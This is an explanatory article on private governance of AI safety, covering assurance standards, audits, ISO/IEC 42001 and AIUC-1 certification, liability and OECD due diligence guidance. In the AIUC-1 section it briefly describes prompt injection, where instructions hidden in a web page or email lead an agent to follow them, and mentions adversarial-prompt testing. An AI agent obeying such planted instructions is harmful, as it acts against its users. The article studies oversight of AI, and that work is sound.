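# Assurance and due diligence as private governance of AI safety

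## What are assurance, due diligence and liability?

In private governance of AI safety, bodies other than the state set rules for AI developers and check whether they follow them. Testing laboratories, auditors, certifiers, insurers and investors all take part, sometimes because the law requires it but often without any legal requirement. Much of the attention goes to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, because their mistakes can affect everyone who builds on those models.

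Most of the practice is either assurance or due diligence. In assurance, an assessor gathers evidence about a company or its system, compares it with stated criteria and reports a conclusion that others can rely on. In due diligence, a company or investor looks for harms that its own activities or investments might cause, acts on what it finds, tracks the results and reports them. Liability, a much older arrangement, supports both by making a company that causes harm pay for it afterwards.

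According to the UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), more than 520 companies worked in the British AI assurance market in 2024, though firms that check other people's systems made up a fairly small part of it.

### The five elements of assurance

People in AI policy use "assurance" loosely. *The case for a broader approach to AI assurance* (Thomas, Roberts and colleagues, 2024) calls it an umbrella term for impact assessments, audits, certification and other ways of providing evidence that a system is legal, ethical and technically robust. Accountants have a tighter definition, which is more useful because anyone who knows it can spot what is missing from a safety claim that only sounds like assurance. It comes from ISAE 3000, the international standard for checking almost anything other than past financial figures, which Malaysian accountants follow as the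 Malaysian Institute of Accountants' *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2022). *The five elements*, a guide from ICAEW, the chartered accountants' institute for England and Wales, explains the definition more plainly. It has five elements: three parties, a subject matter, criteria, evidence and a conclusion.

Suppose a developer announces that it tested its model for cyberattack capability before release. A bank that wants to build on the model would like to know whether to believe this claim.

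The developer is the responsible party, since the model and the claim are its own. The bank is the intended user. The assessor is a testing firm that examines the developer's records and writes a report for the bank. At least one user must be someone other than the responsible party, but ICAEW allows the two to belong to the same organisation, as when a board wants to know whether management's account of the testing is true.

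The subject matter is whatever the assessor examines. Here it is narrower than it sounds, because the developer has claimed only that testing happened and nothing about the results. The claim would be true even if the model had completed every hacking exercise.

Criteria are the benchmarks, and "tested" needs some because it could mean a month of work by specialists or an afternoon's work by one engineer. A usable set might require that the tests covered the version that went on sale, with its safety filters switched off; that they included forty exercises from a named list, with ten attempts at each; and that they ended at least a week before release. ISAE 3000 gives the example of customer satisfaction, which one person might measure by counting the complaints that a company resolved and another by counting repeat purchases. They will get different answers about the same customers. Under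 ICAEW's guide, criteria should be relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable. The criteria for "tested" would be incomplete if the forty exercises left out attacks on power stations.

The assessor might collect dated test logs and a digital fingerprint that ties them to the released version, interview the engineers, and rerun a few exercises. Accountants assess the quantity and quality of such evidence separately, so a thousand pages of logs would still be poor evidence if they came from the wrong version of the model.

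Finally, the assessor writes a conclusion. The assessor can find that the claim holds, that it holds "except for" a stated matter, or that it is wrong. The assessor can also decline to reach a conclusion. This option matters because a developer should not get a clean report by withholding important logs.

If a developer hires a firm to run ten tests of the developer's choosing and list the results, accountants call the job an agreed-upon procedures engagement. The firm reports facts without drawing a conclusion, so the work falls short of assurance, in which the assessor also decides which procedures to run. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for outside audits of the leading developers, reports that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of outside assessments that draw on non-public information. By that account,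 much of today's AI testing is probably closer to agreed-upon procedures than to assurance.

### Who checks, and what they produce

*Conformity assessment* (2020), from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, provides the standard terms for who does the checking. A first-party check comes from the developer. A second-party check comes from someone with a user's interest in the system, such as the bank if it runs its own hacking tests before signing. A third-party check comes from someone who is independent of the developer and has no such interest.

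An outside consultant who works under the developer's control is still doing a first-party check, and so is an investor in the thing being assessed. A regulator protecting consumers can count as a second party. An assessor paid by the developer can still be a third party, because independence here means freedom from another organisation's control or authority.

An evaluation is a test of what an AI model can do or tends to do. An audit is a wider, systematic and documented examination of a company or system against criteria. For example, running the forty hacking exercises is an evaluation, while an audit would check that the developer ran them on the right version and then did what its own policy required with the results. Usage varies. Brundage and colleagues also use "evaluation" for measuring whole organisations. In *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, Homewood,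 Williams and colleagues (2025) prefer "review" for a check against a company's self-imposed rules, because "audit" tends to imply legal obligations, a more formal process and a higher level of assurance.

Certification is a third party's written statement that a system, product or organisation meets a standard. It is distinct from a test or an audit. *ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), a primer from the US standards institute NIST, explains that a test produces information, and somebody still has to decide whether the information is good enough and put their name to the decision. Accreditation is formal recognition that the certifier or auditor is itself competent and impartial. AI has little accreditation. Certificates of competence in AI assurance exist, but in September 2025 the UK government found that none came from an organisation accredited by UKAS, the national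 accreditation service.

### Limited and reasonable assurance

An assessor's conclusion can give limited or reasonable assurance. With limited assurance, the assessor reports having found nothing to suggest that the claim is wrong. Reasonable assurance is much stronger, because the assessor reports that the claim is correct in all material respects.

Limited assurance takes less work than reasonable assurance. The assessor may rely mainly on questioning staff and reviewing summary figures, and examine fewer items. For the hacking tests, the assessor might interview the head of testing and read five logs. For reasonable assurance, the assessor might match every log to the released version and rerun a sample of the exercises.

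Even that is less than proof, and ISAE 3000 is frank about why. Assessors test selectively, internal controls have limits, much of the evidence is persuasive and not conclusive, and judgement enters at every stage. There is usually no percentage attached, either. "Limited" can mean anything from slightly more than trivial comfort to slightly less than reasonable assurance, so anyone who relies on a limited conclusion had better read the assessor's list of what they did. (Brundage and colleagues propose a finer scale for frontier developers, with four AI Assurance Levels.)

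### Conformity and adequacy

Even if the assessor gives reasonable assurance that the developer followed its test plan exactly, the bank doesn't know whether the plan was any good.

Conformity means that a company follows its own rules or a standard, and adequacy means that those rules are good enough to keep risk acceptable. Carnahan and Phelps give the example of a coffee pot, which can fully meet an electrical safety standard and still be dangerous if the standard covers the cord but not the heating element.

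For frontier developers, the rules in question are mostly their safety frameworks, the documents in which they publish how they will assess and reduce severe risks from their models. Homewood and colleagues keep the two questions strictly apart and write only about conformity, which they call compliance. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which companies can voluntarily use to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, covers both. Under one of its measures, companies that sign the code commit to assess for themselves their "Framework adherence", including any lapses and the reasons for them, and their "Framework adequacy", looking at how they expect to develop and use their models over the following twelve months. They must do this at least once a year, and sooner if something casts serious doubt on either. According to the European Commission, the code's safety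 chapter concerns only the small number of companies with the most advanced models.

Outsiders have done some assessment of whether AI companies comply with their safety frameworks and whether those frameworks are adequate, but not much. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes external assessment of compliance as limited so far, partly because there are no standardised external audits. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) is an outside attempt to assess adequacy by scoring the published frameworks against a detailed list of criteria.

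Adequacy is harder to judge than conformity. An assessor can judge conformity if the rule is clear enough to check, but judging adequacy requires someone to decide how much risk is acceptable. The frameworks typically give no explicit numerical limit, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* contrasts with practice in aviation and nuclear power. Someone must also decide beforehand whose harms count. Thomas and colleagues criticise AI assurance for generally overlooking harm done while a system is being built, such as exploitative labour and the energy that training consumes. An assessor could apply the usual criteria flawlessly and still miss these harms.

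### Due diligence

Investors use "due diligence" to mean the research a buyer does before buying a company. In the broader sense, it is a continuing process, and a developer is judged on how well it carries out that process, not on the result. A developer that searched hard for ways criminals might use its model, fixed what it found, kept watch and reported honestly has done its due diligence, even if a criminal then finds a method that nobody could reasonably have foreseen. A developer that never looked has failed to do so, even if no harm results. Civil-law lawyers call this an obligation of means, such as a surgeon's duty to treat a patient with skill and care, as opposed to an obligation of result, which would require the surgeon to cure the patient.

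Due diligence needs no outside assessor and no formal conclusion, and the company doing it often chooses what to look at. But it does draw on assurance. *AI Governance through Markets* (Tomei, Jain and Franklin, 2025) lists due diligence alongside insurance, auditing and procurement as ways markets can govern AI, and notes that audits help with due diligence because a third party verifies what companies say about themselves. When the bank asks for the testing firm's report, it is using the firm's assurance in its own due diligence. The obvious weakness of a duty to follow a process is that companies can document the process more easily than they can carry it out well.

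### Liability

Now suppose that someone uses the model to break into a hospital's computers, and the hospital sues the developer.

Liability for negligence is a duty to pay for harm caused by a lack of reasonable care. The hospital would have to show that the developer owed it a duty of care, that the developer took less care than a reasonable company would have, and that this failure caused the damage. All three are hard to prove, and causation is even harder because a criminal used the model to cause the damage.

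Strict liability is a duty to pay for harm however careful the company was. The hospital would still have to prove that the model caused the damage, but excellent testing records would not be a defence for the developer. Common-law courts have mostly limited this rule to unusually dangerous activities, such as blasting with explosives.

Product liability is the responsibility of makers and sellers for harm from defective products. It is strict only up to a point, although lawyers often describe it as strict. The injured person has to prove a defect, and when the complaint is about the design, many US courts ask whether a reasonable alternative design was available, which is similar to the question in negligence. Whether an AI model counts as a product depends on the jurisdiction.

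Assurance matters most where liability depends on whether a company took reasonable care. Brundage and colleagues argue that businesses adopting AI could use credible audits to show aspects of reasonable care in advance, instead of arguing about them only after something has gone wrong. In the ISO/IEC vocabulary, however, a statement of conformity does not by itself provide a contractual or other legal guarantee. Liability also has an effect before any harm occurs, which is the effect that interests economists, because a company that expects to pay for harm has a reason to prevent it.

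| | Assurance | Due diligence | Liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| When does it act? | At set moments, such as before a release or once a year | Continuously, before and after release or investment | After harm, though the prospect of paying acts earlier |
| Who does the checking? | An assessor, ideally a third party | The company or investor itself | A court, with the two sides' lawyers and experts |
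| What evidence do they see? | What the company agrees, or the law obliges it, to show | The company's own records, or what an investor can obtain by asking | What each side offers or can force the other to disclose |
| Who bears the cost of error? | Those who relied on the report and those harmed; the assessor only if a contract or law makes it pay | Those harmed and investors who misjudged the risk; the company too if a law penalises poor process | The company if a court wrongly blames it; the injured if a good claim fails or the company cannot pay |

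### Why private bodies, and who pays them

Governments already do some of the checking. The UK's AI Security Institute and its US counterpart have tested models before release and found safety problems that the developers then fixed. But Brundage and colleagues want private auditors to do most of it, because frontier models change fast, governments struggle to hire and keep enough people who understand them, and a serious audit needs long access to confidential material, of the kind that companies already show to financial auditors and security testers under strict terms. They also dislike giving any single institution all the power over AI oversight. Confidentiality is currently the weakest of these arguments, because companies withhold information from private assessors too. The UK government lists commercial secrecy among the reasons assurance firms cannot get the information they need.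 Under Brundage and colleagues' scheme, governments would still set minimum standards for auditors, supervise them and punish negligent or misleading audits.

The main worry is that assessors depend financially on the companies they assess. Under ISAE 3000, a legislature, the intended users or the management of the company being assessed may engage the assessor, and management may not rehire an assessor who disappoints it. Brundage and colleagues cite Enron and Wirecard, two companies that collapsed in accounting scandals, as warnings about auditors who depend on a few large clients. This problem is serious in frontier AI, where only twelve companies had published a safety framework by December 2025. A firm that specialises in auditing developers against their frameworks therefore has about a dozen possible customers and can't easily afford to lose one.

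## Who writes AI assurance standards, and what does a certificate show?

Any company that builds or uses AI can apply for an AI certificate, so certifiers have many more potential customers than the specialists who audit frontier developers. The main international certificate is for ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 standard for AI management systems, which are the policies, responsibilities, records and reviews through which a company runs its AI work. A buyer who thinks "management system" means the AI itself will expect too much of the certificate.

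### Who stands behind a certificate

Suppose the developer that hopes to sell its model to a bank shows the bank an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. ISO and IEC wrote the standard but did not assess the developer. They leave that to certifiers, most of them private firms, which are checked by national accreditors such as ANAB in the United States, NABCB in India and UKAS in the UK. The developer chooses and pays the certifier. The bank is supposed to rely on the result but usually has no dealings with the certifier.

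Accreditation begins with a review of the certifier's documents. NABCB's *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026) is a checklist of the rules for certifiers. Next to each rule, the certifier notes which of its manuals or procedures covers it, and NABCB's assessors mark "yes" or "no" and add comments. An accreditor's staff can also observe an audit.

Schellman, an American cybersecurity assessment firm, describes itself as the first ANAB-accredited certifier for ISO/IEC 42001. Accounting firms have since gained accreditation too, including Aprio, which announced its accreditation in July 2026, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *Aprio Accredited to Certify Organizations On International AI Governance Standard* (2026).

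Some well-known documents have no such chain behind them. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) gives companies guidance on finding and reducing AI risks. But Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* points out that the framework has no direct path to certification, so a vendor that calls itself "NIST-certified" for AI is using the word loosely. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing standards that companies will be able to use to show they comply with the EU's AI Act.

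### How a company gets an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate

The developer first proposes a scope, which is the set of products, teams and sites it wants the certificate to cover. It also writes a statement of applicability, which lists the controls it has adopted and explains why it left others out. ISO/IEC 42001 has an annex of controls to choose from. The certifier must make sure the scope includes all the significant processes and risks of the AI system.

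A developer could propose limiting the certificate's scope to "design and support of the customer-service assistant, Dublin office", while another office trains the model that the assistant runs on. The certifier would then have to check that the developer's risk assessment deals with that connection, and the developer could not imply that the certificate covered the other office. It could still put "ISO/IEC 42001 certified" on its website, where few visitors would ask which office the certificate covers.

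Before the audit, the certifier asks the developer whether any material, such as source code or raw data, will be off limits to its auditors. If the certifier decides it can't audit the system properly without that material, the audit can't go ahead until the developer grants access. This rule is sensible, but the certifier has an incentive to decide that it can do without the material, because it wants the job.

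The audit has two stages. In stage 1, the auditors read the documents to work out how the management system is meant to operate. The certifier reviews their written findings before deciding whether to continue. In stage 2, the auditors check whether people do what the documents describe. If the developer's policy requires a round of hacking tests before every release, the auditors might pick three releases, ask for the test records and interview the engineers who ran the tests. Their report must include a disclaimer that the audit relied on samples.

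The certifier agrees the audit dates with the developer in advance and names the auditors early enough for the developer to object to one of them. A guide from the developer normally accompanies each auditor. Certifiers can visit at short notice to investigate a complaint, but they have to tell clients beforehand under what conditions they would do so.

When the auditors find that the developer has broken a requirement, they record a nonconformity and the evidence for it. They are not supposed to suggest the cause or the remedy, because the developer has to work those out itself. A nonconformity is major if it is serious enough to cast doubt on whether the management system can do its job, for example if nobody ran the hacking tests for two of the three releases. The developer must fix a major nonconformity, and the certifier must verify the fix, before the certifier can issue a certificate.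 If the certifier can't verify the fix within six months of the end of stage 2, it has to repeat stage 2. For a minor nonconformity, such as one missing signature, an acceptable plan to fix it is enough.

Someone who took no part in the audit then decides whether to grant the certificate, which lasts three years. The auditors come back for a surveillance visit at least once in each calendar year, and the first visit must come within twelve months of the decision. These visits are narrower than the original audit and cover complaints, earlier nonconformities, what has changed and how the developer has been advertising its certificate. In the third year, the auditors carry out a fuller audit for renewal. A developer that refuses these visits, or that fails the requirements seriously or persistently, faces suspension and eventually loses the certificate.

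AI can change a lot in three years. Between visits, the developer has to report changes that might affect its management system. The rules' examples, as listed by NABCB, are new owners, new managers, new premises, a different scope of operations and major changes to processes. They don't include a new model, so a developer that put a far more capable model through the same procedures could reasonably conclude that it had nothing to report until the next visit.

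### What ISO/IEC 42006 requires of certifiers

Until July 2025, certifiers of AI management systems had no finished international standard of their own. They relied on ISO/IEC 17021-1, which covers certifiers of every kind of management system, from quality control to environmental policy. ISO (2025) then published ISO/IEC 42006, which adds requirements specific to AI. ISO says the new standard is meant to make audits of AI management systems consistent and credible.

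Many of the additions concern auditors' knowledge and experience. Each auditor needs a university-level education or the equivalent, four years of full-time work in information technology or data protection, at least one year of work related to AI systems, and 24 hours of training. They must also have completed ten days of auditing or three audits within the past five years. The audit team must collectively understand machine learning, bias, data quality and the client's line of business, and be able to trace an incident that badly harmed people back to the part of the management system that failed.

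This seems about right for a company that uses software to sort invoices. It is a low bar for a frontier developer, where an auditor with a single year of AI experience may face people who have spent a decade training models. An audit leader would normally need to have taken part in three ISO/IEC 42001 audits. Because somebody had to lead the early audits, three information security audits can count instead for up to two years after the year of publication. Some of the people leading AI audits today may therefore have learned the job in information security.

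The rules on independence are stricter. A certifier may not advise its certification clients on AI management, information security, data protection or risk management. It may not carry out their internal audits either, even if the work is called an "inspection". It may not outsource its audits. It may point out that something could be better, but it may not recommend a particular solution. The client still pays the certifier, however, and how serious that problem is can be judged from how certifiers have behaved in other industries.

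### SOC 2 and AIUC-1

The bank's purchasing department probably knows SOC 2 better than ISO/IEC 42001. SOC 2 comes from the AICPA, the American accountants' institute. *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update* (Umesh, 2026) describes the institute's Trust Services Criteria as the framework that licensed, independent accountants use to assess a company's controls over its information systems. An accountant might check, for example, whether employees who leave the company lose their passwords the same day.

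A SOC 2 audit produces a report with an accountant's opinion, not a certificate, though companies like to call themselves "SOC 2 certified". This helps readers, because a type 2 report, which covers how the controls worked over a period of months, describes the accountant's tests and any exceptions found. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, by contrast, is about a page long, and the detailed audit report goes to the client.

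SOC 2 has little to do with how an AI model behaves, although that may change. The AICPA has proposed new criteria and is taking comments until 15 January 2027, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria* (2026). KPMG expects the revision to cover emerging technologies, including AI.

AIUC-1 is a standard for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with some independence, such as answering a customer's complaint and issuing the refund. A startup, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), launched it in 2025. The standard has more than fifty controls under six headings: security, safety, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and society. They cover risks that older standards barely address, such as prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or an email and the agent follows them.

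An assessment usually takes four to eight weeks, according to Schellman, the first firm that AIUC accepted as an auditor. The customer chooses which agents to submit, typically starting with those that could do the most damage, and AIUC's staff help it find and close gaps. Another auditor, Sensiba, says that auditors review the agent's production code, configuration and logs, and that the agent is then tested with thousands of adversarial prompts before AIUC issues a certificate. AIUC repeats the technical tests every quarter, and the auditor returns every year.

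AIUC-1 goes well beyond ISO/IEC 42001 on testing, but its governance is much weaker. AIUC wrote the criteria, approves the auditors, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells insurance for certified agents, with no outside accreditor overseeing it. An ISO/IEC 42001 certifier that helped a client fix its gaps, as AIUC does, would break ISO/IEC 42006. Zeltser compares the arrangement to that of credit rating agencies, whose customers were the companies they rated. Zeltser also reports the founders' reply that AIUC would lose money on its insurance if it certified bad agents.

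| | ISO/IEC 42001 | SOC 2 | AIUC-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the criteria? | ISO and IEC | The AICPA | AIUC |
| Who does the checking? | A certifier | A licensed accountant | AIUC runs the tests and an auditor collects other evidence |
| Who approves the checker? | A national accreditor, such as ANAB | The bodies that license accountants | AIUC |
| What do they examine? | How a company manages its AI | Controls over information systems | An AI agent and the controls around it |
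| How often? | Yearly visits, with a fuller audit every third year | Usually every year | Tests every quarter and an audit every year |

In October 2026 the AICPA and AIUC began to offer a SOC 2 examination together with AIUC-1 certification, including quarterly retests. Bramwell (2026), in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*, reports that they call this the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risk from AI systems and agents. The combination makes sense because a customer such as a bank needs both secure vendor servers and an agent that doesn't, for example, give refunds to anyone who asks. But "comprehensive" is an overstatement. The vendor still chooses which agent to submit, and AIUC still has several roles.

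Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, calls the joint offering promising but adds that better methods can't guarantee credible results unless the assessors are expert and independent. The point about assessors is right, although Desai runs Schellman, which sells these audits, and so has an interest in strict rules about who may perform them.

### What a buyer can learn about the model

Anthropic, a frontier developer, announced in January 2025 that Schellman had certified its AI management system under ISO/IEC 42001. Most of the companies that advertise AIUC-1 certificates build products for businesses. KPMG holds one for one of its own agents and names Fin, Harvey, Cursor and Lovable as other holders. Fieldguide, which makes AI agents for audit firms, has an AIUC-1 certificate, an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and a SOC 2 type 2 report, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *Fieldguide Earns AIUC-1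 Certification* (2026).

The bank can learn from an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate that an outside firm examined how the developer manages its AI, within a stated scope, and that the developer fixed any serious failings the firm found. This has some value, because a developer with no record of who approved a release, or no process for handling complaints, would struggle to get a certificate.

The bank can't learn from the certificate whether the model will help a criminal break into a hospital's computers. The auditors check that the developer has assessed its risks, chosen controls to match and followed its own procedures. They don't have to test the model themselves, and the standard sets no minimum score for it. Two developers could hold identical certificates even if one's model refused nearly every dangerous request and the other's refused hardly any. To keep readers from mistaking the certificate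 for approval of a product, ISO/IEC 42006 requires a notice on each one that it "does not authorize the labelling of products, processes and services". The holder also may not put the certifier's mark on a product.

The certificate also identifies the version of the statement of applicability it is based on. The bank should ask for that document because it lists the controls the developer chose not to apply. The certifier will normally confirm on request whether a certificate is still valid and what it covers.

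AIUC-1 certification gives a buyer some evidence of how an agent behaves, because someone has attacked the agent and recorded what happened. But Zeltser notes that AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent", which lets the vendor decide what counts as one and which tools and data to include. A buyer should therefore check that the tested agent, including its model version, is the one on sale. The buyer should also ask for the latest quarterly results, because the certificate reflects only the annual audit. In the safety and society categories, which matter most to anyone worried about severe harm, some controls depend on judgement and a vendor can satisfy them with documents alone.

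Many certified agents run on a frontier model from another company. A good result for a legal assistant with its own filters and a narrow set of tasks doesn't show how the same model would behave in a different product or without those filters.

### Rating process and outcomes together

ISO/IEC 42001 auditors look mainly at process, and AIUC's testers look mainly at results. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) tried to build a method that covers both, arguing that either alone is incomplete. A careful team can still produce a bad system, and a careless team can produce a good one by chance.

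The method has four parts. The assessor begins with a table of who is responsible for what at each stage, from the original idea to monitoring after launch. It covers managers, designers, developers, the organisation that uses the system, its everyday users and the people it affects. The second part is a list of interview questions for each group, to find out whether they met their responsibilities. The third is a "maturity matrix" that describes good practice at every stage. The assessor uses it to grade both how people worked and what they produced, drawing on the data, the models and experimental results. The last part is a report template, which borrows from business accounting and includes recommendations for improvement.

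The researchers tried the method on a tool that tags business documents at a large private company and on a tool that a government agency uses to allocate housing assistance. They also interviewed six experts with practical experience of AI assurance, auditing or governance. They concluded that the method was sound and comprehensive, that very different organisations could use it, and that it revealed problems specific to each system. They also learned that assessors need some flexibility in how they carry it out, and that the timing of the assessment within a project matters.

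This is encouraging but proves very little. The people who designed the method also applied it, so the two trials can't show how well other people could use it, or whether two independent users would give the same system the same grades. The six experts judged how useful the method seemed but didn't use it. Nor did the trials show that it catches more than a competent auditor would without it, and Kim and colleagues accept that one-off audits may turn up similar problems. They define effectiveness as a causal link between using a method and getting the desired effect, which two cases can't establish, and they call for larger and longer studies. They treat the idea that better process leads to better outcomes as a widely accepted premise and don't claim to show it. ISO/IEC 42001 rests on the same premise, so it would be good to see it tested.

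Both systems were very different from a frontier model. A housing tool has one purpose and a known group of people it can harm. An assessor of a general-purpose model would have trouble even listing the people to interview.

### Making assurance a profession

If a certificate's value depends heavily on who did the checking, an obvious remedy is to train and license assessors, as countries do with doctors and accountants. Groves, Winecoff and Bogen (2025), in *Going pro?*, a study for the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Center for Democracy and Technology, interviewed 15 people who work in AI assurance or know it well. The interviewees broadly agreed that an assessor needs technical and legal knowledge and experience of managing risk, but disagreed about how much of each is needed and who should award qualifications.

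Some of them were also wary of standards. A shared standard makes assessors' work more consistent but can also narrow it, because an assessor with a checklist has less reason to look beyond it. Groves and colleagues recommend certifying assessors in separate tracks, since assessing lending software requires different knowledge from assessing a social media feed. They also warn that certification won't solve everything, and that governments' turn towards deregulation leaves more to market pressure.

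Writers on AI assurance disagree about what "third-party" means. Kim and colleagues apply it to anyone outside the team that builds and runs the system, which could include other employees of the same company. Groves and colleagues reserve it for assessors who have no contract with the company they assess. ISO's rules require every certifier to sign a contract with its client, so no ISO/IEC 42001 certifier is a third party by that definition, although every independent certifier is one under the ISO/IEC vocabulary.

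In its September 2025 roadmap, the UK government promised to bring together a consortium to draft a voluntary code of ethics and a skills framework, as groundwork for professional certification. It also announced an £11 million fund for new assurance methods.

Meanwhile, firms and professional bodies have introduced their own services and qualifications. PwC UK (2025) launched a service that gives formal independent assurance over AI controls, separate from its advisory work. ISACA, an association for IT auditors, has created an advanced qualification in AI audit, open to accountants and holders of established audit qualifications, among others (Datacentre Solutions, *ISACA launches 'groundbreaking' advanced in AI Audit (AAIA) Certification*). AIUC continues to approve auditors, and Sensiba (2026) announced its full accreditation in November. In the same month, Desai was still asking the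 industry to agree on minimum qualifications. A buyer who wants to check an AI assessor's competence can therefore consult a national accreditor, an accountancy body, ISACA or AIUC, each with its own test.

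## How does a due diligence process work, and what does it check?

A careful buyer might ask to see more than a certificate during due diligence. The modern version of due diligence comes from the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011. Under the Guiding Principles, companies should study the harm they might do to other people as well as the risks to themselves, which they have always studied.

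The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, uses the same approach in its guidelines for multinational companies and divides it into six steps. A company should:

1. embed responsible conduct in its policies and management
2. identify and assess the harms it might be involved in
3. stop, prevent or mitigate them
4. track whether its measures work
5. communicate what it has done
6. provide a remedy, or help to provide one, if it has caused or contributed to harm.

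In the UN text, Principles 15 and 16 cover the policy commitment, 17 to 21 cover the steps from identifying harms to communicating about them, and 22 and 29 to 31 cover remedy. The steps overlap in practice, and a company repeats them as its products and suppliers change.

### What the OECD asks of AI companies

The OECD applied the six steps to AI in its *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*, which is voluntary for companies. It released the guidance at the India AI Impact Summit in 2026, according to AusNCP, the Australian office that promotes the OECD's standards. All OECD members, 17 partner governments and the EU back the guidance, according to the launch post *The OECD's new responsible AI guidance*.

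Suppliers of AI inputs include data-labelling firms, cloud providers, chip makers and investors. The OECD wants them to find out which of their customers build AI systems, and to ask any that look risky about their own due diligence.

Developers have by far the longest list of due diligence steps. The term includes companies that adapt someone else's model for a particular business. Developers should keep a register of their systems, review test results, consult the people their systems could affect, protect model weights from theft and be able to switch a system off. A developer that isn't confident it can train a safe model at the planned scale could consider training a smaller or weaker one. If severe harm is already happening, the developer should stop developing and deploying the system until it can manage the risk.

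Companies that use AI should list every way they use it, examine the risky uses more closely, run their own tests where they can, and talk to the workers affected.

OECD Watch, a network of civil society groups, complains in *New OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* that the guidance has no proper list of the harms AI can do and ignores governments that might misuse AI. The OECD left the list out so that the guidance wouldn't go out of date. That is a fair reason, but without a list, a small company has little idea where to start looking for harms.

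Anyone who thinks a company has ignored the OECD's guidelines can complain to a National Contact Point, a government office that offers mediation and publishes a final statement. The process depends on the company's willingness to take part.

### A hospital group buys a diagnostic assistant

Suppose a group of twelve hospitals wants an AI assistant that reads scans and patient notes and suggests diagnoses to doctors. A small vendor sells one, which it made by adapting a frontier developer's general-purpose model. The group would have a contract with the vendor but not with the developer.

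The group starts by writing a policy (step 1). The board puts a senior doctor in charge, decides how much risk to accept and lets the purchasing department reject products on safety grounds. Nobody knows yet whether managers will follow the policy when a hospital is short of radiologists. The group also sets its own risk limits, so the policy could be complete but lax.

To identify the risks (step 2), the group sends the vendor a questionnaire based on the OECD's list. It asks which standards the vendor has committed to, which harms it has found, how it ranked and addressed them, how it tracks the results and how it would remedy any harm. The vendor might be able to answer some of the questions about management with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. The group also consults radiologists and patients. The vendor can't answer questions about the underlying model, so it forwards them to the model's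 developer, which sends back a link to its public documentation.

The group now has a risk register, but it doesn't know what data the underlying model was trained on or whether the patients in the vendor's tests resemble its own. It can use academic studies, safety ratings and campaigners' reports to fill some of the gaps, and the OECD advises it to keep pressing the vendor for information in the meantime.

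### Which risks come first, and who is responsible?

The group can't deal with everything at once. Under the OECD's guidance, it ranks risks by likelihood and severity, and severity depends on how grave the harm is, how many people it reaches and whether anyone can undo it. Part of the group's register might look like this:

| Risk | How grave? | How many people? | Can anyone undo it? | How likely? |
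|---|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant misses tumours more often in one ethnic group | Very | Dozens a year | Often not | Fairly likely |
| Patient records leak through the vendor | Serious | Every patient | No | Unlikely |
| Workers who labelled the training images suffer psychological harm | Serious | A few hundred | Partly | Likely |
| Draft reports are too long | Slight | Every doctor | Yes | Almost certain |

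The long reports clearly come last. Choosing what comes first is harder because the OECD gives no formula for combining the columns. One hospital group could put missed tumours first and another could put the leak first, and both could defend their choice. The OECD expects a company to consider and monitor both severe but unlikely risks and mild but likely ones, and encourages it to explain its ranking in public. Ranking is even harder for frontier developers because they have no long accident record from which to estimate the likelihood of the most severe harms, such as help with building a biological weapon.

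How a company should respond to a harm depends on its involvement. If it causes the harm, it should stop and remedy it. If it contributes, it should stop contributing, remedy its share and press the others involved to act. If it is linked to the harm only through a supplier or customer, it should use its influence, which the OECD calls leverage, but it doesn't have to remedy the harm itself.

The OECD illustrates contribution to harm with a company that sells software for monitoring workers. A customer with a record of union busting uses the software to help it dismiss suspected union organisers. The seller has contributed to the harm because the software's intended use was likely to cause harm and the customer's record made harm even more likely. If a university gets the same software for a research project and then monitors its own staff without their consent, the seller has not contributed,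 because nothing about the stated purpose or the customer suggested this would happen.

By the same reasoning, the hospital group would probably contribute to missed tumours if it used the assistant on children after the vendor had warned that the assistant had been tested only on adults. The vendor would be linked to the image labellers' distress if it bought its images from a firm that gave the labellers no support. The OECD gives a nearly identical example about a skin cancer detector, and adds that the developer may go from being linked to the harm to contributing to it if it keeps buying and does nothing. Due diligence can therefore cover harms during development, which Thomas and colleagues complain that AI assurance mostly overlooks.

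### From the contract to the complaint

To prevent the worst risks (step 3), the hospital group begins with a trial at two hospitals, where a doctor reads every scan before seeing the assistant's suggestion. It also tests the assistant on 1,000 old scans with known diagnoses. The documents for this step are an action plan and a contract in which the vendor promises to give notice before changing the underlying model.

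Rare errors remain unknown. If a certain tumour appears in one scan in 500, the test will include about two examples, far too few to show how often the assistant misses it.

The group has some leverage over the vendor, which needs customers, but hardly any over the frontier developer. The OECD acknowledges that general-purpose AI has so few developers that a company may be unable to end its relationship with one. It advises companies in this position to keep monitoring the relationship and to reconsider whether to stay in it when circumstances change. It also suggests concentrating on such "control points", because checking that one central company does its own due diligence can remove the need to check many others.

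After the launch, the group tracks results (step 4) by comparing the assistant's suggestions with the diagnoses that doctors later confirm. This produces a quarterly monitoring report. But doctors may not discover a missed tumour for a year, and a patient who moves to another hospital may never appear in the figures.

The group then publishes a summary of its risks, measures and results, and tells patients that doctors use the assistant (step 5). Because the OECD lets companies protect commercial secrets, readers can't tell how much the vendor's confidentiality clause kept out of the summary.

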